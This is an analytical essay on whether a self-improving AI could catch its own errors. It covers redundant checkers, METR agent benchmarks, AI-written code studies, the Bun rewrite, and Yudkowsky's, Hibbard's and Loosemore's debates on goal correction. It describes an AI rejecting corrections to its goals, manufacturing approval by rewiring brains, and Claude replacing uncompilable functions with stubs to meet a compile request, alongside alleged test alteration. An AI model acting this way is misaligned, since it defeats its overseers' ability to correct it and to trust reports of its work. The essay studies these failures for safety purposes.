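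Yudkowsky wrote both sides of this conversation, and he warned that a project in which it actually happened would be far behind in its work. He wanted the AI to have many overlapping ways of recognising an error, so that no single fault could disable them all. He thought anything he could imagine going wrong should also look wrong to such an AI, because it would know that he was a fallible programmer. Faults he couldn't imagine are harder to cover, and he admitted that enough coordinated errors could break any mind that can physically exist.

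### How much several checkers help

Overlapping checks are an old idea in engineering. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. The machine has many copies of each part and uses the majority's output, and the parts that count the votes can be unreliable too. His result is the strongest general reply to the complaint about checking, since it shows that a system can correct its own errors even if every component sometimes errs. But each part must fail rarely enough, and the failures must be independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

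Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of bad edits, and the AI installs an edit if at least two of them approve it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two checkers miss the same bad edit is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. The trio is more than 30 times as good as a single checker.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses come from a fault that all three share. All three then fail together on 0.2% of bad edits. Their other misses are independent, at a rate of about 0.8% each, and add roughly 0.02%. The total is about 0.22%, more than seven times the earlier figure. Adding two more checkers with the same fault barely helps. Five independent checkers would let through about one bad edit in 100,000, but five that share the fault would still let through about one in 500.

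The AI could be stricter and install an edit only if all three checkers approve it, although it would then reject more good edits. The table gives the chance that a bad edit gets through under each rule.

| Share of each checker's misses that all three have in common | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| A fifth | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| Half | 0.51% | 0.50% |
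| All | 1% | 1% |

The stricter rule is about 300 times as safe as the majority rule when the checkers are independent. If they share a fault, the two rules give almost the same result, because no voting rule can help when every checker makes the same mistake.

Hardware failures are often close to independent, since one worn-out component doesn't usually wear out its neighbour. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of duplicated hardware doesn't immediately carry over to software. Software faults come from design rather than wear, so every copy of a program has the same faults and gives the same wrong answer.

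One remedy is to have different people each write a program to the same specification, then run the programs side by side and accept the majority's answer. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and for a long time interested mainly people working on safety-critical systems, because N programs cost about N times as much as one. It relies on the hope that programmers who work separately will make different mistakes.

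Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same requirements, then ran each version through a million automated tests. If the versions failed independently, you could calculate how often several should fail together from their individual failure rates. For example, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 tests should both fail on the same test about once in a million. Joint failures were so much more common than this that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Jack Ganssle, who edits the engineering newsletter The Embedded Muse, describes many versions failing in exactly the same way on the same inputs.

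Programmers can make the same mistake independently. If three people write separate programs to count the days between two dates, all three may forget that 1900 was not a leap year, because the usual rule is that every fourth year is one. They can then outvote two other programmers who got it right. An error in the specification is worse, because every programmer who follows the specification will reproduce the error.

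Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures, and had limited their conclusion to the particular problem their programmers solved. The experiment undermines the practice of multiplying small failure rates together to get a very small one, but it doesn't show that several versions are no better than one. In the table, three checkers that share a fifth of their misses still let through less than a quarter as many bad edits as one checker.

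An AI that writes three checkers for itself is in a worse position than 27 separate programmers. If it misunderstands what a checker is for, it will probably build the same misunderstanding into all three. Yudkowsky was sceptical about using several AIs to check each other for another reason. He wrote that groups of people are often more trustworthy than individuals because people make excuses for their own errors and outsiders are less likely to accept them. He didn't expect an AI to make excuses, and he thought that anything two AIs could do, one could do as well. That may be right for two copies of the same AI. But a second AI with a different design could be useful because it has different blind spots, even if neither AI makes excuses. A group that a single AI simulates on its own code would share that AI's blind spots.

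Ken Thompson showed in a 1984 lecture that a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run, can pass a hidden back door on to new versions of itself while its source code looks clean. An AI that inspected only the compiler's source code wouldn't find such a back door, and neither would a second AI that inspected the same code. An independent check would have to use a compiler with a different history.

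Cost was once the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program from one specification. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming* reports that people have started to experiment with producing them. The remaining question is how often the versions fail together, and the same question arises when a language model reviews its own work.

Testing can't easily settle whether two checkers fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failure when the required reliability is extremely high. Suppose designers want two checkers to miss the same bad edit no more than once in a billion. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, they would need to test about 3 billion bad edits without a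 single joint miss. At 30 seconds per edit, one after another, this would take nearly 3,000 years. The designers could argue instead that the checkers must be independent because different teams wrote them in different ways, but Butler and Finelli didn't consider such subjective arguments strong enough to justify treating independence as an axiom.

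## Whether more capable AI systems make fewer coding mistakes

Yudkowsky had no seed AI on which to test his premises. The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 are a partial substitute, because they write and repair real software and researchers can give the same tasks to weaker and stronger ones. Researchers can therefore test two of the five premises: that a more intelligent AI makes fewer errors on a given task, and that an AI recognizes its errors as errors. The agents mostly edit other people's code rather than their own, but the skills are much the same.

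### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures reliability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. For most of its more than one hundred software tasks, METR has paid skilled people to do the task and recorded how long they took. An AI agent attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which this curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it passes through 80%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

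An agent fails a task if its result doesn't pass an automatic check. The cause may be a bug, a misunderstanding or a decision to give up early, so the horizon combines mistakes of every kind.

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

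A self-modifying AI would need to succeed far more than 80% of the time, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimating one from the existing curve requires an assumption about how failures arise.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made the simplest assumption. In his model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute that a human would need for the task. It therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, it succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through the first hour and then the second. The horizon for any success rate p follows from the 50% horizon:

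T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours can do two days of skilled work half the time. Its 80% horizon would be 16 × 0.322, or about 5.2 hours. Its 99% horizon would be 16 × 0.0145, so it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes or less.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its reported 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, well short of the 5.2 hours that a constant failure rate would predict from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The difference may not mean much, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 9.6 hours, a constant failure rate would predict the reported 80% horizon.

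By then, Ord had given up the constant rate anyway. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here S(t) is the chance of succeeding on a task of length t, and s sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is less than 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the start without failing will probably finish. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower failure rate throughout a task, but nearly the same k as older ones.

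The table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and shows how much the results depend on the assumption. The last row uses the kind of curve METR fits, drawn through the 80% value reported for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Assumption about failures | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Rate that falls during the task (k = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |
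| METR's type of curve | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes |

The rival curves give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about two and 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about 17. Ord called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the curves fit the data about equally well.

### Whether agents recover during a task

Ord took the good fit of his first model as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer, possibly because people were better at correcting their mistakes. A failure rate that falls during a task would be more encouraging, since it could result from an agent repairing its early errors.

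But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern without any recovery. Suppose an agent makes one run at each of 100 long tasks. On 50 easy tasks it has a 5% chance of failing in each hour, and on 50 hard ones it has a 50% chance. About 28% of the runs fail in the first hour, mostly on hard tasks, so most of the remaining runs are on easy ones. About 21% of the remaining runs then fail in the second hour, and about 15% of those still going fail in the third. The overall failure rate falls, although the rate on each task is constant.

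Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, however precisely anyone measures them. A curve that appears to show a falling rate could also come from a constant or even rising rate on every task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on a two-hour task.

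In METR's original data, both runs succeeded more often than that for the five frontier models Zhao examined. Under his assumptions, this is evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao gave another possible explanation, that human working time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. METR's description of OpenAI's GPT-5 fits this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

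Time horizons are weak evidence about whether an agent notices its mistakes partway through a task. Kwa and colleagues looked at this more directly by reading records of failed runs, 31 by an early GPT-4 model and 32 by a newer one. Newer models adapted much better after a mistake, while the older model often repeated an action that had already failed. The newer models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. This matches the contrast between a sorting routine, whose faults soon become apparent, and a goal system, whose faults may not.

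### Code that passes its tests

Automatic checks can overstate how well an AI system codes, because code can pass them and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. In a 2025 METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects and passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of the passing patches was ready to merge because of problems such as missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches they reviewed, which came from agents released up to late 2025. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, so their results don't establish a trend.

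Some of these rejections concern style, which would matter less to an AI that maintains its own code. Missing tests would matter more, because if the AI adds a feature without tests, its checker has nothing to run when a later edit breaks that feature.

Automatic checks can also be too strict. In the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, an AI reads a description of a bug in a real project and writes a patch, which automatic tests then check. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found many faulty tests in both benchmarks. A faulty test may reject a correct patch for lacking a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message.

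Faulty tests limit what a benchmark can show about very good programmers. If 5% of the problems in a benchmark have tests that reject every correct answer, an AI that never makes a mistake will score 95%. An AI that scores 97% must have passed some faulty tests, perhaps because it saw the expected answers in training. As models improve, faulty tests account for more of their apparent failures, and the score eventually reflects the benchmark's flaws more than the models' ability.

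### AI-written code at one company

Users and other programmers run into faults in working software, even without a benchmark's tests to reveal them. Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which colleagues review and then merge or reject. If the change later causes problems, somebody may revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

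Code quality seems not to have declined much. The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

These figures would be more reassuring if people had kept checking the code as carefully as before. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a revert, so less careful checking could keep the revert rate low while faults build up.

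The total number of faults can also grow even when the fault rate doesn't. After allowing for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimated that AI use raised pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.8 and reverts by a factor of 1.4. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old human code or new AI code, which would lead to opposite conclusions about the AI.

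He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality but said they couldn't rule out problems that develop more slowly. The earlier research they cite is mixed. Some studies found that AI-written code contained more shortcuts for later programmers to clean up, or needed rewriting more often. One controlled experiment found that later developers had no more trouble working with code written with AI help.

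The study can't show whether stronger models wrote better code. Three new Claude models came out during the period, and output rose after each, but AI use was also rising throughout the company. When He and colleagues added an imaginary August 2025 release to their statistical model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

### The translation of Bun

A large project from 2026 gives a better idea of which mistakes a strong model still makes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

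Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. In 11 days, they translated 535,496 lines of Zig into a Rust program that passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

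By July, he knew of 19 regressions (faults that the old version didn't have) and reported that all had been fixed. The new program had about 780,000 lines of Rust, so there was one known regression per 41,000 lines. The true rate must be at least as high, since the count leaves out undiscovered faults.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is as the programmer expects. This assertion also added a file to a list that Bun needed later. In Zig, the code inside Bun's assertions runs in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that Claude chose is left out of the version that users receive. As a result, the file was no longer added to the list in that version, although the debugging version still behaved correctly.

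Another regression came from a temporary value that was never replaced. Claude had used 64 where the original program used up to 2,048, with a comment that a later stage would supply the proper number. As a result, the number of long file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that had more.

These are implementation errors, because the specification was to behave like the old program. The project had a specification error earlier, when Sumner asked for all the modules to compile and Claude met the request by replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He corrected this by changing the reviewers' instructions. Whether an AI would do this deliberately, to pass a test it knows it should fail, is a separate question from whether it is competent.

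Translation suits an AI unusually well because it can consult the old program on almost any question about what the new one should do. A seed AI that invents a better way to plan would have no old planner to match. Some developers also doubted the test results. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics said that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass, and users were reporting faults that the Zig version didn't have. Sumner wrote that no tests had been skipped or deleted, but that doesn't rule out that some were altered.

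Outside users disagreed about the result. Prisma, a software company that put the Rust version into production, found that it behaved better than the stable release it had been testing, but thought parts of the code still needed an audit. Tero Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeated delays and more than 5,000 open pull requests. In one month, an automated account had made 15,800 commits (recorded changes) to the project, while Sumner had made 790.

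The first stable release came out on 20 August and fixed over 2,900 issues, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). On 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166. Neither total separates faults introduced by the translation from older ones, so neither clearly updates the count of 19.

### Finding bugs that people missed

The same project is also evidence that AI can remove faults. In July, Sumner listed 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version had fixed. One left several megabytes of memory in use each time Bun built a project. After 2,000 builds in a test, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609. Part of the improvement came from Rust, which frees memory automatically in places where Zig relies on the programmer to remember. But an earlier attempt to fix the leak in Zig had not succeeded, and Sumner thought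 that without AI, the realistic alternative was to keep fixing such bugs one at a time.

Bun's developers also set up a program that continuously feeds unusual inputs to Bun. When it finds a failure, Claude reproduces the bug and writes a fix, which a person reviews. After 100 billion runs, this had produced about 15 pull requests.

DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran a contest in which automated systems searched real programs for security flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems combined language models with conventional tools. They found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 77% in the August 2025 final, where they also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security.

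These results support Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI could read code and find errors that programmers had left in it. An AI that finds a bug people missed for 27 years is better than those people at one kind of search. But finding some bugs is easier than finding all of them. Even the best combined result in DARPA's contest missed 23% of the planted flaws, and nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. The flaws in these searches were all errors by any standard, such as crashes and misuse of memory, so the searches didn't test whether an AI can spot code that runs properly but serves the wrong purpose.

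### Reviewing its own work

An AI that repairs itself has to find faults in code it wrote, and language models have had particular trouble with this. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui tested it by planting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, as though the model had just written it. The errors ranged from simple slips to wrong steps in mathematical reasoning, so this was not a test of coding.

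Across 14 models, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%. Roughly speaking, when the models could correct an error in somebody else's text, they failed to correct the same kind of error in their own nearly two thirds of the time. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by about 89%.

Tsui suggested that the cause was training data. People usually publish finished answers, so the data contains few examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Models trained by trial and error to reach correct results learn to recheck their work, and they had a much smaller blind spot. This supports a weaker form of premise 2. Training can improve a model's ability to find its own errors, but a model can be good at finding errors in general and still be poor at finding its own.

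Sumner arranged the Bun translation to avoid this problem. Each reviewer was a separate copy of Claude that saw the new code but none of the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the writer had passed a block of memory to a library to be closed later, then released the memory immediately. The library would have used the released memory and then released it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer found the fault.

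Sumner thought that the copy of Claude that writes the code is biased towards getting it accepted, much as a human author is. Yudkowsky had not expected this of an AI, but in Bun's case a fresh copy of the same model did find faults that the copy that wrote the code had missed.

Two reviewers read every line of the translation before Claude committed it, but regressions such as the vanishing assertion still got past them and the writer. All three were copies of the same model, so if one judged the new code equivalent to the original, the others probably would too.

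Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common.

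The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. More capable models may therefore not solve the checking problem. If two weak checkers each miss 10% of bad edits, independently of each other, both miss the same bad edit 1% of the time. If two strong checkers each miss only 2%, but half of those misses come from a fault they share, they also let through about 1% together, even though each misses only a fifth as many bad edits as a weak checker.

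The 60% figure can't be used directly in this calculation because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both miss the same fault. It also comes from multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from code review. However, Knight and Leveson's programmers made overlapping mistakes in real programs, even though people who learned to program at different universities had less in common than models trained on much the same text.

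### Error rates on tasks of a fixed length

METR's figures allow a rough test of premise 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 20% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Under the three assumptions in the table, Claude Mythos Preview would fail on between 1% and 6% of such tasks. Its 80% horizon was about 12 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, after little more than a year. METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set, the new estimates generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

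This is good evidence for premise 1, at least for tasks with a clear automatic check. People may still see as many failures, because they give stronger models harder work. Someone who gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet one-hour tasks and then gave Claude Mythos Preview 16-hour tasks would see about half fail each time.

METR's measurements also don't show the failure rate approaching zero at any level of capability. To be 95% confident that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, but a METR evaluation has about 1,000 runs in total. The 30-second checker would allow an AI to edit itself 2,880 times a day, and even at one failure in 1,000, it would make about three bad edits every day.

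## Mistakes an AI would have no reason to correct

An AI judges a proposed change by its current goals. If those goals are wrong, it will see a correction as damage, however well it can program. Suppose designers want an AI to make people's lives go well, but the supergoal they write gives it credit for every report of satisfaction it receives. The AI later considers an edit that would replace this supergoal with what the designers meant. It correctly predicts that its successor would collect fewer reports, so it rejects the edit. Its code has no bug to find, and a better programmer with the same supergoal would make the same decision.

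Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* describes this problem with an AI that has three supergoals and programmers who want to remove the third. Judged by the AI's current goals, refusing is better, because its future self will then work towards all three goals instead of only two. A badly specified AI would therefore not choose to become good, by the same reasoning that keeps Gandhi from choosing to become evil.

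### Treating written goals as evidence

Subgoals don't have this problem, because an AI has no reason to ignore evidence that a plan won't work. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be open to correction in the same way. Under what he called external reference semantics, the AI treats the goals its programmers wrote as evidence about the right goals, not as their definition. The right goals exist outside the AI, as a room's temperature exists outside the thermometer, and the AI's current description of them may be mistaken.

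In his worked example, the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. It also knows that programmers seldom mislabel an action and are more likely to speak up about a bad one. Yudkowsky imagined 100,000 possible worlds, divided like this:

| | Programmer calls it Friendly | Programmer calls it unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

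If the AI hears "unFriendly", only the worlds in the middle column remain possible. The action is unFriendly in 9,000 of those 9,009 worlds, or 99.9%, so one remark is enough to reverse the AI's belief that the action is Friendly. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence in that belief rises from 90% to about 95%.

The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to let its programmers keep correcting it. Suppose it can't tell which of two goals they meant, and it has a 50% chance of choosing the right one if it guesses and a 90% chance if it asks. Cutting them off would then leave it worse off by its own standards. According to the wiki summary by Alex_Altair, an AI needs external reference semantics as soon as it can resist changes to its supergoals or think of protecting them.

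All this works only if the AI treats the programmers' approval as evidence that a goal is right. An AI that thinks approval is what makes a goal right has reason to manufacture approval. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with four short dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The first AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and refuses to revise its goals because that would mean fewer copies. The second believes its real supergoal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and offers to rewire his brain to maximize that satisfaction. The third accepts the programmer's correction, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth remembers that it has been wrong about goals before, so it asks the programmer before acting.

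External reference semantics covers an AI's goals but not the machinery that handles them, which the programmers may also have designed badly. Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics to cover that machinery. The AI regards its whole design as the result of a chain of causes that includes its programmers' intentions, so it treats a line of code as evidence of what a programmer thought the code should be. A typing slip, a poor design or stray radiation may have interfered with that chain, and the AI should undo the interference, as a typist corrects "frqendly" to "friendly".

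An AI built like this might have kept the line in the old checker that prohibited edits to the goal system, even though the specification didn't mention it. If it considered why somebody wrote the line, it would probably guess that the programmers didn't want anyone to edit the goal system and forgot to specify that, and it could check with them before installing anything.

But an AI that examines its origins might also conclude that its programmers were wrong about everything and go its own way. Yudkowsky countered with a rule that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. The AI got its standards from the programmers, so if they were hopelessly deluded, its grounds for condemning them would be worthless too. He admitted that nothing in the rule stops it from being applied to earlier and earlier causes, back to a time before life on Earth, when nothing had a purpose that could make anything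 else valid.

### What Aileen already has to understand

The 2002 dialogue shows how Yudkowsky expected the scheme to work. In it, a programmer tells Aileen to heed programmers who are horrified. Their horror suggests that somebody built the AI wrongly but doesn't prove it, because selfish programmers might be horrified to find that their AI had become altruistic, and then the AI would be right. When Aileen asks how the two cases differ, the programmer answers that the selfish programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas the people in the four earlier dialogues would still object.

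Aileen then asks what it should do if greater intelligence made every human selfish. The programmer tentatively replies that it should at least respect all six billion living people equally and check its conclusions with a programmer. Aileen also works out a defence against manipulation. If the programmers start contradicting what they taught it about recognising mistakes, just to make it agree with them, they are more likely to be the ones who are wrong.

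Aileen can follow this conversation only because it already understands a great deal, including what an intention is and how people would think if they were cleverer. Programmers would have to give an AI those ideas before it could use them to correct anything. They would also have to make the AI act on them, and the code for that could contain its own specification error. If they wrote "do what we will say we meant" when they wanted "do what we meant", they would again get the AI that rewires brains.

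So under this scheme, the programmers can be wrong about many particular values, as long as they are right about where the AI should look for better ones. Yudkowsky accepted this, and thought an AI would need some correct content about Friendliness to find the rest, just as a seed AI needs some working code.

In the message that contained the dialogue, Yudkowsky tentatively called his scheme "structurally inescapable", because the AI should recognise any fault he could imagine. The following year Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that the institute's guidelines never defined terms such as "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". Yudkowsky conceded that the theory was incomplete. He wrote that a finished version would have to refer only to things that physically exist, the information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how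 to perform. He worried more about programmers whose definitions didn't do what they expected than about selfish ones.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, divided the problem into four parts. Designers need a class of properties that an AI can provably keep however often it rewrites itself, and an AI that proves it keeps a particular property in that class. They also need a reliable way to translate a human intention into such a property, and the intention has to be good. Causal validity semantics was an earlier attempt at this translation. He still wanted the AI to examine the entire process that created it and report anything a person would call a mistake, with perhaps 90% confidence, but he was "still trying to figure out" how. In June 2006, he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would call correct, except perhaps a standard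 result about the value of information, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

In *SIAI critique*, Hibbard (2003) had also objected to causal validity semantics itself, arguing that a theory of Friendliness shouldn't require the AI to model its own creation, since any adequate intelligence would model the world anyway. Hibbard was right that it would, and a superintelligent AI might know in detail what its programmers had been thinking. But causal validity semantics also requires the AI to change its goals because of what it learns, and a good model of the programmers wouldn't make it do that.

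### Hibbard and the smiling faces

In 2001, Hibbard proposed using reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to do whatever earns it a reward. Designers would reward the AI for human happiness, which hard-wired code would recognise from people's faces, voices and body language. In a draft circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky suggested that if this code gave a tiny picture of a smiling face the same score as a smiling person, an AI that could rearrange matter as it liked might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard called the scenario inconsistent because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human being.

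Yudkowsky replied that distinguishing two things is different from classifying them the way somebody wanted. Suppose the AI's training data consists of three smiling people, labelled good, and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled bad. The rule "a smiling person" fits all 15 examples, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". When the AI later sees its first smiley, it may detect every difference between the smiley and a person, but it can't tell from the smiley which rule the trainers had in mind, and more computing power doesn't supply the missing information.

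He compared this with a well-known and possibly apocryphal story about a US Army neural network. The trainers wanted it to detect camouflaged tanks, but their photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect clouds.

Hibbard answered that people broadly agree on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as they do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. He was right that an AI could learn this, since it could easily learn that nobody considers a smiley a happy person. But the designers would still have to choose the reward, and they could make a mistake there too. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI rewarded for human agreement might build molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

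Hibbard also complained, with some justification, that by 2004 he had replaced hard-wired recognition with an AI that keeps learning what happiness is. Hard-wired code stays as crude as when it was written, however intelligent the rest of the AI becomes. The smiley scenario therefore fits such code much better than it fits an AI whose idea of happiness improves along with the rest of its knowledge.

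Hibbard (2012) eventually found a different fault in the newer version. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he wrote that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This AI could recognise satisfaction and would produce real satisfaction, but in people it had altered for that purpose. Yudkowsky's second dialogue of 2001 describes much the same failure. Hibbard still thought the smiley claim was wrong, but he called it moot now that he had admitted the true error, and he had replaced the proposal with another.

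### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Loosemore (2014) thought that nearly all such scenarios contradicted themselves. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, refers to an AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human pleasure. The AI decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed something like this, so it is odd to call an AI that proposes it superintelligent.

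In Loosemore's main argument, a superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning is fallible. Many of its abstract concepts have no sharp boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short, so its conclusions can depend on where it stops. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan conflicted violently with what they intended, and that a design error was the likely cause, it should suspect that they were right. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he accused people who warn of such AIs of relying on it without noticing the contradiction.

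He associated the doctrine with AIs that store both facts and goals as explicit statements and calculate a score for every outcome. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals would work the same way as thoughts, so no single statement of a goal could override everything else the system knew. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the first kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people were already examples of the second.

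Loosemore predicted that an AI of the first kind would repair itself. It would notice the conflict between its behaviour and its known fallibility, turn itself into a swarm system, and store the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions as securely as it could. This claim is bolder than Yudkowsky's case for self-correction, because Loosemore expected intelligence to correct mistakes in the goal as well as in the code.

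The main reply is that an AI could be humble and still choose the drip. Suppose it expects 95 units of pleasure from the drip and 60 from leaving people alone. It takes Loosemore's warnings seriously and allows a 20% chance that it has misjudged the drip, which would then produce nothing. The expected pleasure is 0.8 × 95 = 76, which is still more than 60. If it allowed a 40% chance of error, the expected pleasure would fall to 57 and the AI would hold back, but only until experiments had convinced it that the drip works. All its doubts are about how much pleasure the drip will produce. It believes the programmers when they say they meant something else, but its score doesn't depend on what they meant.

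Telling an AI to do what its designers mean doesn't avoid the problem, even if the AI later becomes intelligent enough to work out what they meant. A weak, early AI receives the instruction, and its code's interpretation of "what we mean" becomes the standard for judging all later edits, including edits to that standard. If the interpretation is slightly wrong, a superintelligent successor will understand exactly what is wrong with it but will still have inherited it as a goal. The designers can't consult the successor before they write the code it will develop from.

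Loosemore's prediction that the AI would repair itself has the same problem. An AI that considered its conclusions infallible would not doubt its design. An AI without that belief could doubt its design, but it would still need a reason to prefer a design that gives more weight to people's wishes, and a goal of maximising pleasure doesn't provide that reason.

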